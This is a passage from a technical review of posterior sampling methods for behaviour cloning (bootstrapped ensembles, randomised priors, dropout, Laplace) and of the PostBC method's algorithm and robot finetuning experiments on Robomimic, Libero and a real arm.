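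Nobody needs a special method to sample from a bell curve. The value of Proposition 4 of Wagenmaker and colleagues is that its recipe uses only fitting. Add fresh noise of variance σ² to each recorded action to get ã_i, draw a target μ̃ from the prior, and find the μ that minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n(\mu-\tilde a_i)^2+\sigma^2(\mu-\tilde\mu)^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat\mu=\frac{\sum_i\tilde a_i+\sigma^2\tilde\mu}{n+\sigma^2}.$$

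The noise and the target both have mean zero, so the mean of μ̂ is the posterior mean. Its variance is (nσ² + σ⁴)/(n + σ²)², which simplifies to σ²/(n + σ²), the posterior variance. Since μ̂ is a sum of normal variables, it is also normal, and is therefore an exact posterior sample. Repeating the recipe with new noise and a new target gives another, independent sample.

For example, suppose the only recorded action is 0.5, the noise is 0.15 and the target is −1.2. The sample is then (0.65 − 0.048)/1.04, or about 0.58. With no recordings, it would have been −1.2. All the variance comes from the target when there are no data, but after one recording only 4% does, and the rest comes from the noise.

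The proposition extends a lemma from *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018). The lemma covers any model whose output is a weighted sum of fixed inputs. For neural networks, the paper proposes a variant in which each network is paired with a second network whose random weights stay fixed, called the *randomised prior function*. The first network is trained so that the sum of the two outputs fits its noisy data. The sums agree near the recordings but differ far from them, where training does not make each network cancel its prior function.

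This variant is also exact in linear models. In deep reinforcement learning, it significantly outperformed pulling the weights towards a random target. Osband and colleagues suggest that a major reason is that a network has far more weights than outputs, so it makes sense to state prior beliefs about the outputs rather than the weights.

### Resampling the recordings

Adding the right amount of noise requires knowing σ, which may differ from state to state. The *bootstrap* doesn't require σ, because its randomness comes from resampling the recorded actions. It draws n actions from the n recorded ones with replacement, refits the model to them, and repeats. Wagenmaker and colleagues found that the bootstrap typically worked better than adding noise to the actions.

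In the one-state example, the variance of the refitted mean is the sum of (a_i − ā)² divided by n², where ā is the average recorded action. Averaged over datasets, this is σ²(n − 1)/n². For σ = 0.2:

| Recorded actions | Posterior variance | Average bootstrap variance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0385 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.0196 | 0.0100 |
| 4 | 0.0099 | 0.0075 |
| 100 | 0.00040 | 0.00040 |

With one recording, every resample is identical. With four, the average doesn't show how much the bootstrap variance differs between datasets. Four actions sometimes happen to lie close together, and in one dataset in ten the bootstrap variance is below 0.0015, less than a sixth of the correct value.

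The same problem appears with discrete actions. *Ribbon* (Gibson, Tipton and colleagues, 2026) starts from the *Bayesian bootstrap*, which gives the recordings random weights from a Dirichlet(1, …, 1) distribution instead of resampling them. Each action's refitted probability is the sum of the weights on its recordings, so the probabilities follow Dirichlet(n₁, …, n_A), whereas a uniform prior gives Dirichlet(n₁ + 1, …, n_A + 1). For the earlier counts of 7, 1, 0 and 0, the average of all the refits is the cloned policy. Every refit gives the last two actions probability zero, so bootstrapping a table of counts restores none of the actions that cloning loses.

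A bootstrap needs another source of variety where data are thinnest. A random prior target supplies it in a state with no recordings. But in a state with one recording, the target restores only 0.0015 of the missing 0.0385 if every resample contains that recording.

In practice, programs resample the whole dataset at once, which leaves any one recording out of about 37% of the resamples. The prediction of a network trained without that recording depends on similar states and on the network's prior function or random starting weights, so it can differ from the other networks' predictions. The resulting spread can also be too large. For an isolated recording of 0.5 in a large dataset, resampling combined with a random prior target gives a standard deviation of 0.65 instead of 0.196.

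Proposition 4 requires a prior target or prior function, but Wagenmaker and colleagues' networks have neither. Where resampling changes little, the networks' disagreement must come from the randomness of training.

The unit of resampling also matters. Suppose ten demonstrations contain 1,000 camera frames in total, and one includes a nudge that lasts 20 frames. If the program resamples individual frames, the chance that a network sees none of the nudge is below two in a billion. If it resamples whole demonstrations, the chance is 35%, which is more sensible because 20 consecutive frames of one nudge are not 20 independent decisions. Wagenmaker and colleagues resampled whole demonstrations for Robomimic but single state-action pairs for Libero, so the Libero networks' predictions may have been too confident for manoeuvres that appeared in only one demonstration.

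### Ensembles and what they cost

A *deep ensemble* omits the resampling. It trains K networks on the same data from different random starting weights, usually with the data in a different order. In a linear model with more weights than recordings, if the starting weights are normally distributed and training fits the recordings exactly, each trained model is an exact posterior sample for a demonstrator without randomness. This is because gradient descent changes the weights only in directions that affect the fit to the recordings and leaves them unchanged in all other directions. If the demonstrator's actions are partly random, the ensemble is overconfident at recorded states, because its members all agree there.

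The costs of the main approximations differ mostly in how often one has to train and how often one has to run a network:

| Method | Training | Each prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Deep or bootstrapped ensemble | K networks | K runs |
| Dropout | One network, trained with dropout | One run per sample |
| Laplace approximation | One network, then its curvature | One run plus linear algebra, or one run per sample |
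| Variational inference | One network with about twice the parameters | One run per sample |
| Markov chain | A long run that stores many sets of weights | One run per stored set |

PostBC's ensemble adds no computation at run time, because the networks' covariance is used only to set the noise during training. Each network is also simpler than the policy, since it predicts one action directly instead of using diffusion. For Libero, Wagenmaker and colleagues trained five networks for 25,000 steps each and the policy for 50,000. They used 10 networks on the real arm and 10 or 100 on Robomimic.

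Five networks are very few for estimating a covariance. Even if they were perfect posterior samples, an estimated standard deviation would typically be off by about 35%, compared with 7% for a hundred networks. The predictions of five networks can also vary along at most four independent directions, while a Libero chunk has 28 dimensions (four movements of seven numbers each).

Diffusion policies make disagreement between ensemble members harder to measure, because two runs of the *same* policy can differ. *Safe Uncertainty-Aware Learning of Robotic Suturing* (2025) samples one action sequence from each diffusion policy in an ensemble and uses the covariance of these sequences as its measure of epistemic uncertainty, so the measure also includes demonstrator randomness. *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes several alternatives, including DECU,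 which compares the members' noise-removal steps partway through generation, before each member's action is determined.

### Approximations that train one network

*Dropout* switches off a random subset of a network's units at each training step. Leaving it on at run time gives a different prediction on each run, and researchers often treat these predictions as posterior samples. Osband and colleagues proved that duplicating every recording many times does not change the spread of the predictions, because the training loss is an average over the data and so stays the same.

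With a fixed dropout rate, the spread of a model's outputs may not shrink as recordings are added. Suppose a model has one weight, dropout removes it 10% of the time, and the recorded actions average 0.5. After training, the model outputs 0.5 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise, which gives a standard deviation of 0.15. It stays at 0.15 whether there is one recording or a hundred, but for σ = 0.2 it should be 0.196 after one and 0.02 after a hundred. Tuning the dropout rate on the data helps but does not guarantee the correct spread. *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that dropout is also hard to apply to large pretrained robot models that were trained without it.

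The *Laplace approximation* fits a bell curve to the posterior, centred at the trained weights. The curve is narrow in directions where the loss curves steeply, because the data determine the weights well there. The approximation is exact for the one-state Gaussian example. However, it cannot represent a separate set of weights that fits equally well, and it is a poor fit for the tabular posterior, where the density over an unseen action's probability peaks at zero, the edge of its range.

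Laplace also depends on the assumed noise level. If the model assumes σ = 0.2 but the demonstrator's actions really vary by 0.4, then after a hundred recordings Laplace gives the mean a standard deviation of 0.02, when it should be 0.04. The bootstrap avoids this error because it uses the actual spread of the actions. Gibson and colleagues designed Ribbon to keep that advantage without retraining. It computes the gradient of each recording's loss at the trained weights, then uses linear algebra to estimate the effect of reweighting the recordings. But if a cloned policy fits every recorded action exactly under squared error, these gradients are all zero, so Ribbon would estimate zero uncertainty.

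Variational inference, which QVIRL used for rewards, can also fit a distribution to a network's weights. The usual *mean-field* version gives each weight an independent Gaussian, which doubles the number of learnable parameters (*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, 2026). Assuming independence can understate uncertainty. If two weights have a correlation of 0.9 in a Gaussian posterior, the best mean-field fit gives each only 19% of its true variance.

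Markov chain methods come closest to the exact posterior. Langevin sampling, for example, takes gradient steps with added noise. With an accept-or-reject step like PolicyWalk's, it converges to exact posterior samples, as *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways* (2026) explains. But convergence can take a very long time and depends on settings such as the step size. In *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026), sampling gave better predictions and uncertainty estimates than the approximate methods, but the networks had only about 700 parameters, compared with about 11 million in the ResNet-18 image encoder of Wagenmaker and colleagues' robot policies.

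### How good the approximations are

Direct comparisons with a true posterior are rare, because the true posterior usually can't be computed. *Quantum parameter estimation with uncertainty quantification from continuous measurement data* (2025) compared an ensemble with the true posterior for a physics problem, and the two overlapped almost completely over most of the range tested. But that posterior was over a physical quantity given one measurement record, and each network already output a bell curve for that quantity, so the match does not show that the disagreement between networks is the right size.

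A weaker test is whether predicted variance is higher where errors are larger. *Perturb and Correct* (2026) reports rank correlations between predicted variance and error, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no relation. The correlations include values from −0.21 to 0.92 for Laplace and from −0.12 to 0.86 for dropout, so either method can be informative on one problem and slightly misleading on another.

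In imitation, the main evidence concerns ranking too. Keller and colleagues compared a two-policy ensemble with an estimate from a single robot policy on simulated household tasks. The single-policy estimate is the posterior variance of a *Gaussian process*, a bell-curve prior over whole functions:

$$u(z)=k(z,z)-k(z,Z)\,(K+\lambda I)^{-1}\,k(Z,z).$$

Here z is the policy's internal description of the current observation, Z holds the descriptions of the training observations, and k measures similarity, from 0 for unrelated observations to 1 for identical ones. K holds the similarities among the training observations, and λ is a noise variance.

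If n training observations are identical to the current one and the others are unrelated, this reduces to λ/(λ + n), the one-state formula with λ in place of σ². The general formula also covers states that are similar but not identical. With λ = 0.04 and a single training observation whose similarity to the current one is 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.87, close to the prior value of 1.

This estimate did about as well as the ensemble at identifying tasks the policy would fail, and it was up to 50 times faster to compute. But it ignores the recorded actions, so it does not show in which direction a movement is uncertain. It also fails if the policy represents unfamiliar scenes in the same way as familiar ones. Keller and colleagues found that scores on these tests depend mainly on recognising which tasks have few demonstrations. Within a task, chance differences between attempts obscured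 most of the signal. A method can therefore score well on these tests even if its posterior over the demonstrator's actions in any particular state is poor.

Ensembles of cloned policies can also fail to disagree when a learner leaves the demonstrations. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* (2026) rewarded a learner for staying where a bootstrapped ensemble agreed, with a threshold set from the ensemble's variance on expert data. For learners whose actions followed a Beta distribution, the variance often stayed below the threshold, so nearly every action earned the reward. The variance alone cannot show whether these learners stayed close to the demonstrations or the ensemble failed to disagree when they left.

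### When an ensemble is a set of posterior samples

One Bayesian interpretation treats ensemble members as approximate posterior samples because each ends near a peak of the posterior. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice* (2025) says this requires the members to find different peaks, and the peaks to be sharp and equally high. Otherwise, the ensemble represents the peaks in the wrong proportions. For example, if the posterior gives one kind of demonstrator twice the probability of another, random starting weights need not lead to the first twice as often. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) notes that adding members does not help, because even an infinite ensemble does not converge to the true posterior. The same paper adds that variants with convergence guarantees have not outperformed plain ensembles in practice.

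*Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes* (Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang, 2025) makes the stronger claim that a deep ensemble is an *exact* posterior under a prior learned from the data. They argue that if the prior is unrestricted, any prior that makes the data most probable puts all its weight on networks with the maximum likelihood. Those networks all have the same likelihood, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities unchanged. An ensemble of such networks is one of these priors, so it is also the posterior.

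The theorem is correct, but its condition is too weak for cloning. Ten copies of one network would satisfy it, and so would a single cloned policy. In a table of counts, maximum likelihood fixes the policy in every visited state, so an ensemble that meets the condition is certain of the demonstrator's behaviour after one visit. The condition also excludes bootstrapped ensembles like PostBC's, whose members maximise the likelihood of resampled data instead of the original. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues say that the learned prior is arguably too strong, and that their result does not show which of the many optimal priors gives the best uncertainty estimates.

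The critics ask what the variance of an ensemble measures. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, studied models that compute D random features of the input and train only the final layer, starting from zero, to fit N recordings exactly. They proved that the average of infinitely many such models equals one infinitely wide model. The variance among members is therefore the expected squared change in a prediction if the model became infinitely wide, which is a fact about model size. When the features are Gaussian, it is

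$$\text{variance}=r^2\,\frac{\lVert h\rVert^2}{D-N-1},$$

where r² is the posterior variance of a Gaussian process and ‖h‖ measures the complexity of the fitted function. The ranking of inputs is then right, but the scale is not. With six recordings, going from 200 to 400 features halves the variance without any new data. With the features common in neural networks, even the ranking can be wrong, and in Dern and colleagues' experiments the two variances differed substantially.

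This is consistent with the exact result for linear models with random starting weights. Those weights are in effect a draw from a prior, and training preserves that draw wherever the data do not constrain the model. Dern and colleagues' models start from zero, so they contain no such draw, and their disagreement disappears as the models get larger. Real networks fall between these two cases. Randomised prior functions add such a draw deliberately.

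The members of an ensemble are therefore exact posterior samples if the model is linear with Gaussian noise, and each member fits freshly perturbed actions together with its own draw from the prior. Outside that case, the term is accurate only if the size of the members' disagreement shrinks at the right rate as recordings accumulate. Wagenmaker and colleagues claim only a principled approximation, and PostBC can tolerate some kinds of error. If the ensemble's standard deviations are all too small by the same factor, a single adjustable weight on the noise corrects them. But no weight can correct an ensemble that ranks states wrongly by uncertainty, because the policy will vary most in states where the demonstrator's behaviour is already clear.

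## Training one policy on actions perturbed by posterior noise

PostBC measures how much an ensemble of simple networks disagrees at each recorded state, which shows where the demonstrator's behaviour is uncertain. It then trains a single diffusion policy on the demonstrations, with noise the size of that disagreement added to the actions. It uses the disagreement only during training, so the robot needs only the diffusion policy to act.

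### Measuring the disagreement

Algorithm 1 of Wagenmaker and colleagues makes K bootstrapped copies of the demonstrations. On each copy it trains a network f_ℓ to predict the recorded action from the state, using squared error. These networks are plain regressors, which always give the same action for the same state. If f̄(s) is the average of the K predictions at state s, their covariance there is

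$$C(s)=\frac1K\sum_{\ell=1}^{K}\bigl(f_\ell(s)-\bar f(s)\bigr)\bigl(f_\ell(s)-\bar f(s)\bigr)^{\top}.$$

The diagonal of this matrix holds the variance of each part of the movement, and the other entries show which parts vary together.

Regressors are enough because Proposition 4 requires only samples of the demonstrator's *average* action. Wagenmaker and colleagues say that regressors also usually need fewer training iterations than a diffusion model. On the real arm, they trained each regressor for 300 passes through the data and the policy for 800. But for one simulated lifting task with five demonstrations, they trained a hundred regressors for 10,000 passes each and the policy for only 3,000.

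Here is an example with invented numbers. The corn rests against the pot, and the demonstrator moved the gripper 11 mm sideways and 4 mm down. Five regressors predict:

| Regressor | Sideways (mm) | Down (mm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 4 |
| 2 | 12 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | 14 | 4 |
| Average | 10 | 4 |

The variance is 8 sideways and 0.4 downwards, so the standard deviations are about 2.8 mm and 0.6 mm. The regressors' predictions are therefore fairly close together for how far down to move and much more spread out for how far across. The covariance is positive, at 1.2, because the regressors that predict a longer sideways movement also tend to predict a deeper one.

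### Perturbing the recorded actions

Algorithm 2 is ordinary diffusion training with one extra line. Each time the program uses a recorded pair (s, a), it draws noise w from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance C(s), and replaces the target a by

$$\tilde a=a+\alpha w.$$

In the example, one draw might be 3.1 mm sideways and 0.7 mm down. With α = 1, the policy then trains on a movement of 14.1 mm sideways and 4.7 mm down. The next time the same pair comes up, the draw might be −2.0 and −0.1, making the target 9.0 and 3.9. With α = 2, the first draw would give a target of 17.2 and 5.4. The sideways targets are centred on the recorded 11 mm, and the regressors' average of 10 mm only helps to set the size of the noise. In a state where the regressors agree to within a fraction of a millimetre, the targets would hardly change.

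Diffusion training adds its own noise, which the network learns to remove. Removing it leaves the *perturbed* action, so the posterior noise stays in the policy's behaviour.

The noise also has to be redrawn on every pass through the data. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, explain that a sufficiently flexible diffusion model, trained for long enough, reproduces exactly the actions stored with each observation. Camera images almost never repeat, so each usually has only one stored action. If PostBC perturbed each action once and kept the result, the policy could memorise the shifted action. With new noise on every pass, the policy trains on hundreds of versions of the action and has to learn their spread.

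### Why this amounts to cloning plus noise

Suppose the demonstrations contain n recorded actions a₁, …, a_n for state s. During training, the targets for that state follow the distribution

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathcal N\bigl(a_i,\;\alpha^2C(s)\bigr).$$

Sampling from this distribution means picking a recorded action at random, as the cloned policy does, and adding Gaussian noise. A generative model that fits its targets accurately therefore behaves like a cloned policy with posterior noise added to its output. For the bell-curve demonstrator from the previous section, this noisy policy is exactly the posterior mean policy when α = 1.

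The argument holds only if the model learns the whole distribution of targets. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026), a paper on cloned driving policies, points out that the prediction that minimizes squared error is the average of the targets. The posterior noise averages to zero, so a policy trained on squared error would learn to ignore it.

Wagenmaker and colleagues train the policy on perturbed actions instead of adding posterior noise to a cloned policy's actions at run time, which would require running the regressors at every step. Their approach also suits DSRL, a finetuning method they use that learns which starting noise to feed into a diffusion policy. By choosing the starting noise, DSRL can choose among the perturbed actions, whereas it could not control posterior noise added afterwards.

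### Scaling the noise is different from mixing policies

In Theorem 1, α is the probability of acting on the posterior mean policy instead of the cloned one. In Algorithm 2, α controls the size of the noise on every action, although Wagenmaker and colleagues describe it as a way to vary the weight of the mixture in Theorem 1.

Suppose the cloned policy always outputs 0.5 in some state and the posterior noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. A mixture with α = 0.1 leaves nine actions in ten at exactly 0.5, and about 3% of all actions land more than 0.2 away. Scaling the noise by 0.1 instead perturbs every action with a standard deviation of 0.02, which practically never moves one by 0.2. The mixture occasionally produces actions far from 0.5, which finetuning needs to discover something new. A program could implement the mixture by adding full-strength noise to only one target in ten.

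The two versions are the same when α = 1, Wagenmaker and colleagues' usual setting, but the theorem uses a much smaller weight of at most 1/H. In an episode of a hundred steps, the theorem's policy follows the cloned policy at 99% of steps or more, while PostBC perturbs every action. The theorem's guarantee on average reward therefore doesn't apply to PostBC. Some of the simulations used α = 2 or α = 4, which are too large to be mixture weights.

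The printed algorithm also leaves the scale of the noise unclear. Its covariance formula sums K terms without dividing by K, although the text describes the sum as an "empirical variance", which would include the division. This is probably a slip, but it would make the noise too large if the experiments used the formula as printed. In the corn example, the sideways standard deviation would be 6.3 mm instead of 2.8 mm, and with a hundred regressors it would be ten times too large.

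The published settings do not rule out an undivided sum. Wagenmaker and colleagues used α between 0.25 and 1 with a hundred regressors, 1 or 2 with ten, and 2 or 4 with five. If the code divides by K, these weights differ by up to a factor of 16. If it doesn't, the real multiplier is α√K, which only ranges from 2.5 to 10. Tuning α around an undivided sum would be expected to give smaller ensembles larger weights, as happened here, but the tasks, datasets and finetuning methods also differed, so the pattern is weak evidence. Anyone reusing these values of α should check the code first.

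### What noise around a recorded action misses

In a table of counts, the posterior mean gives every action some probability, however different it is from the recorded ones, whereas Gaussian noise mostly produces actions close to them. Suppose the recorded action is 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the demonstrator sometimes takes the action −0.5 instead. The policy lands within 0.1 of −0.5 about once in 300,000 draws. Doubling α increases the standard deviation to 0.4 and raises this to about once in 110, but the policy then typically misses the recorded action by 0.4.

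The regressors cause a further problem when the demonstrator has two ways of doing something. Suppose there are four recordings in effectively the same state, two passing an obstacle on the left (−1) and two on the right (+1). Each regressor predicts the average of its own resample, and these averages have a standard deviation of 0.5. PostBC adds that noise to every recorded action, so about 16% of its targets fall between −0.5 and 0.5, where the obstacle is. If all four recordings go left instead, which happens one time in 16 even if the demonstrator chooses sides by a coin toss, every resample contains the same actions, so the regressors agree and PostBC adds no noise. PostBC therefore adds a lot of noise when both routes are in the data but none when one is missing. Real regressors would still disagree somewhat because of their random starting weights and the influence of neighbouring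 states, but there is no particular reason for that disagreement to favour the missing route.

PostBC can also leave out some of the demonstrator's own randomness. In the bell-curve example with σ = 0.2, the exact posterior mean policy has a standard deviation of 0.201 after a hundred recordings, nearly all of it from the demonstrator's randomness. The posterior noise alone has a standard deviation of 0.02. If the hundred recordings come from slightly different camera images and the diffusion policy memorises one action for each, its actions at any one image vary only by the posterior noise.

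Chew Chia and colleagues found this kind of memorisation in an artificial task with four equally likely kinds of valid action. After training on 1,000 observations with one action each, a diffusion policy queried at a training observation almost always produced the kind of action recorded there. Drawing 100 samples instead of 10 barely helped to find the other three. With 100,000 observations, the policy learned all four because it generalised across observations. How much demonstrator randomness PostBC loses therefore depends on the size of the dataset.

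Chew Chia and colleagues also built their own version of PostBC for a simulated robot that unloads boxes from a truck. The demonstrator in this task, a motion planner, picks at random which box to take and how to grasp it. PostBC widened the policy's range of actions but brought it only slightly closer to the demonstrator's. Before any search or finetuning, it also succeeded far less often than ordinary cloning. They attribute this to the noise not adding the other choices the demonstrator could have made.

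The drop in success may be partly due to their settings. They did not tune α, and each regressor made only about four passes through the data, compared with 300 to 10,000 in Wagenmaker and colleagues' experiments on Robomimic and the real arm, so some of the disagreement between regressors may have come from unfinished training. Each action was also a sequence of 32 steps with five numbers per step, or 160 numbers in total, and the predictions of ten regressors can vary along at most nine directions in this 160-dimensional space. Better settings might make the policy more reliable, but adding noise around one grasp would still not produce a different grasp.

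### States outside the recordings

A Bayesian learner should be least certain in states that no demonstration reached. PostBC never computes a covariance for those states, because Algorithm 2 only uses recorded ones. If no demonstration had the corn behind the pot, the regressors' predictions might differ widely for that position, but the finished policy does not use the regressors. How much its actions vary there depends on how the diffusion network generalises from recorded images. If little noise was added to the actions paired with the most similar images, the policy's actions may vary just as little in the new position.

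Adding the noise at run time would produce different behaviour, because the program would run the regressors on the new image. Wagenmaker and colleagues call the two procedures equivalent for a sufficiently expressive model, but their argument covers only states that appear in training. Sun and colleagues partly address this gap by generating new observations with matching actions, learning both from the demonstrations. PostBC instead keeps the recorded observations and assumes Gaussian noise.

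### Acting from the ensemble instead

One could also skip the second algorithm and let the ensemble control the robot, either by averaging its members' actions or by picking one member for each episode. The members could be regressors like PostBC's, or complete diffusion policies, which take much more compute to train.

| Method | Cost of one action | Consistency within an episode | Several ways of doing a task | Measure of doubt |
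|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostBC | One diffusion policy | New noise at each action | Yes, if they are in the data and the policy learns them | None |
| Average of K regressors | K regressors | Consistent | Blends them | Disagreement, at no extra cost |
| One regressor per episode | One regressor | Consistent | At most one per state in each episode | Only by running the others |
| One diffusion policy per episode | One diffusion policy | Keeps the member's tendencies | Yes, if the member learned them | Only by running the others |

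Averaging is the weakest option for finetuning, because it removes the variety the ensemble was meant to supply. It also takes a lot of compute if the members are diffusion policies. On the real arm, the policy took 16 denoising steps to produce an action, so averaging ten such policies would take 160.

Keeping one ensemble member throughout an episode takes no more computation at run time than a single policy of the same kind, though the other members must be stored in memory. It also avoids the incoherent motion that independent noise can cause. But a regressor always gives the same action in a given state, so Best-of-N would have N identical candidates. Drawing candidates from all ten regressors would give at most ten different actions, while PostBC can generate as many as the search needs. An ensemble of diffusion policies would offer both variety within a state and consistency across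 an episode, but would require training K full policies. Wagenmaker and colleagues did not test acting with either kind of ensemble, so it is unknown how the effect on finetuning would compare with PostBC's.

The clearest advantage of the ensemble is that its uncertainty remains available while the robot acts. The robot could, for example, score an action a by aᵀΣa, where Σ is the covariance of the members' predictions at the current state. *Disagreement-Regularized Imitation Learning for Image-Based Continuous Control with Gaussian and Beta Policies* uses this score to set the rewards when training a separate learner. The score measures how much the members disagree along the direction of the action. One flaw is that it also depends on the action's size, so halving a movement divides its score by four even though the members disagree as much as before.

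PostBC computes the same kind of covariance but discards it after training. Sampling the finished policy many times doesn't recover it, because the spread of the samples combines epistemic uncertainty with demonstrator randomness. In the corn example, a spread of 2.8 mm would look the same whichever of the two caused it.

Ordinary generative policies can also blur epistemic uncertainty with real randomness. In *Conditional Flow Models Convert Epistemic Uncertainty into Apparent Aleatoric Variance*, Sharma, Shetty and colleagues (2026) studied flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models and carry random noise to an output along a learned path. When a model had not yet learned how the output depends on the input, its samples spread out more than the true data, even if the true output was almost fixed. More training or data reduced the extra spread. Sharma and colleagues note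 that the learned distribution alone cannot show which part of the spread is real randomness.

That result and the memorisation that Chew Chia and colleagues describe apply at different stages of training, so they need not conflict. A policy that has not yet fitted its data may already be too wide, and PostBC's noise widens it further. The noise is meant for a policy that has become too narrow by memorising a small dataset.

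A robot could have both varied actions and a measure of uncertainty if it ran the regressors alongside PostBC's policy. On the real arm, this would require ten extra passes through an image network at each step, in addition to the 16 denoising steps. The robot could then measure how much the regressors' predictions differ in new states too, including those where the policy had learned no extra variety.

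## What the robot experiments found

Theorem 1 does not apply to PostBC's practical version, so only experiments can show whether it works. Wagenmaker and colleagues tested it in two robot simulators and on a real arm. In each setting, they measured how often the policy succeeded before finetuning and how much finetuning improved it.

### Tasks, demonstrations and finetuning methods

Robomimic provided three tasks: lifting a block (Lift), moving a can into a bin (Can) and fitting a nut over a square peg (Square). Each task had its own policy, which received the state of the arm and the objects as numbers instead of camera images. The demonstrations came from Robomimic's multi-human datasets. According to *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?* (Dong, Polonsky and colleagues, 2026), six people recorded these datasets, two of them experienced, two intermediate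 and two novices. The "demonstrator" in these tests is therefore a mixture of several people's good and bad habits.

For Libero, one policy learned 16 tasks in three simulated kitchen scenes from camera images and written instructions, with 25 demonstrations of each task. The policies for the real arm, a WidowX 250, learned from the ten corn demonstrations. Wagenmaker and colleagues also finetuned the same policies on a task that no demonstration showed, in which a banana replaced the corn and the robot only had to pick it up.

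The experiments compared PostBC with ordinary cloning and with cloning plus uniform noise, which perturbs the recorded actions by the same amount in every state. Uniform noise is the more informative baseline because it separates the benefit of adding any noise from the benefit of adding it where the regressors disagree. The Robomimic experiments also included ValueDICE, an imitation method that trains a policy to visit the same states as the demonstrator instead of copying the action in each one.

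They used three finetuning methods, all with rewards that record only success or failure:

- DSRL leaves the diffusion policy unchanged and trains a second policy to choose its starting noise.
- DPPO changes the diffusion policy's own weights to make successful behaviour more likely.
- Best-of-N works as described earlier for the corn task, but in simulation its value function learns from 1,000 or 2,000 attempts.

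Wagenmaker and colleagues limited the number of demonstrations so that the pretrained policies had room to improve. For DSRL and DPPO, they used 5 demonstrations of Lift, 10 of Can and 30 of Square. For Best-of-N, they used 20 of Lift and 300 each of Can and Square, though datasets of 300 are not small.

### Best-of-N in simulation

The largest gains came on Libero. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over all 16 tasks.

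| Libero, 16 tasks | Cloning | Uniform noise | PostBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before finetuning | 22.2 | 20.9 | 23.5 |
| Best-of-N, 1,000 attempts | 33.1 | 43.1 | 55.1 |
| Best-of-N, 2,000 attempts | 36.3 | 47.6 | 63.4 |

The three policies were about equally good before finetuning, but after 2,000 attempts PostBC was 27 points ahead of cloning and uniform noise was 11 points ahead. Wagenmaker and colleagues tried several sizes of uniform noise and reported the best, so PostBC's remaining 16-point lead is their strongest evidence that it matters where the noise is added. Some of that lead may come from another difference, which is that PostBC varies the amount of noise between parts of a movement and uniform noise does not.

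PostBC led in all three kitchen scenes. Cloning did worst in the second, where its success rate rose from 11.4% to 23.9% after 2,000 attempts, while PostBC's rose from 12.3% to 49.5%.

The Robomimic results are closer:

| Task and stage | Cloning | Uniform noise | ValueDICE | PostBC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift, before finetuning | 71.0 | 68.0 | 25.5 | 69.7 |
| Lift, 1,000 attempts | 59.4 | 61.5 | 44.4 | 74.2 |
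| Lift, 2,000 attempts | 68.1 | 76.1 | 47.6 | 81.3 |
| Can, before finetuning | 43.1 | 42.3 | 14.2 | 44.7 |
| Can, 1,000 attempts | 70.3 | 77.9 | 17.0 | 75.0 |
| Can, 2,000 attempts | 76.9 | 82.4 | 41.8 | 84.5 |
| Square, before finetuning | 17.9 | 17.8 | 5.7 | 18.1 |
| Square, 1,000 attempts | 44.8 | 48.1 | 6.9 | 52.4 |
| Square, 2,000 attempts | 54.4 | 54.2 | 8.3 | 56.8 |

After finetuning, PostBC beat cloning in all six comparisons and uniform noise in five. The exception was Can with 1,000 attempts, where uniform noise led by 2.9 points. Many of these margins are small compared with the variation between training runs. PostBC's lead over cloning is more than twice its standard error in four of the six comparisons, but its lead over uniform noise is more than twice its standard error only on Lift with 1,000 attempts. The Robomimic results are therefore good evidence that noise helps Best-of-N,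 but much weaker evidence that the noise has to follow the posterior.

ValueDICE started so far behind that its results say little about the value of a posterior.

Best-of-N finetuning can make a policy worse. Assuming the scores before and after finetuning are for the same policies, the cloned policy's success rate on Lift fell from 71.0% to 59.4% with 1,000 attempts, and was still only 68.1% with 2,000. PostBC's final lead on Lift is about 13 points over the finetuned cloned policy, but about 10 over the same policy before finetuning.

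The two PostBC scores on Lift also come from differently trained policies. The policy tested with 1,000 attempts used 100 regressors and a noise weight α of 1, while the one tested with 2,000 used 10 regressors and α = 2. The rise from 74.2% to 81.3% is therefore not due only to more attempts. On Square, α also went from 1 to 2.

### DSRL and DPPO

After finetuning with DSRL, PostBC clearly outperformed cloning and uniform noise on Square. Wagenmaker and colleagues call its gains on Lift and Can modest, although it needed about half as many samples as cloning to reach 75% success. On the seven tasks of the second Libero scene, they report that finetuning was efficient from PostBC but failed from the other two starting points.

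With DPPO they again single out Square, where PostBC reached 75% success with about half the samples that cloning needed. DPPO can move the policy towards actions it did not take at first, but starting with a wider range of actions still helped. This is presumably because DPPO learns only from what its current policy tries, and a policy that seldom succeeds gives it little to learn from.

### Swapping the policies on Lift

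A broad policy could help Best-of-N by collecting attempts that provide more informative training data for the value function, or by supplying better candidates at test time. To separate these effects, Wagenmaker and colleagues used one policy to collect 2,000 attempts on Lift and another to supply the candidates.

| | Cloning supplies the candidates | PostBC supplies the candidates |
|---|---|---|
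| Cloning collects the attempts | 68.1 | 82.7 |
| PostBC collects the attempts | 29.4 | 81.3 |

PostBC reached about the same success whichever policy had collected the attempts, so on this task the gain came from the choice of actions at test time, not exploration. However, the two scores have standard errors of 1.9 and 5.7 points, so exploration could have added several points without a detectable difference.

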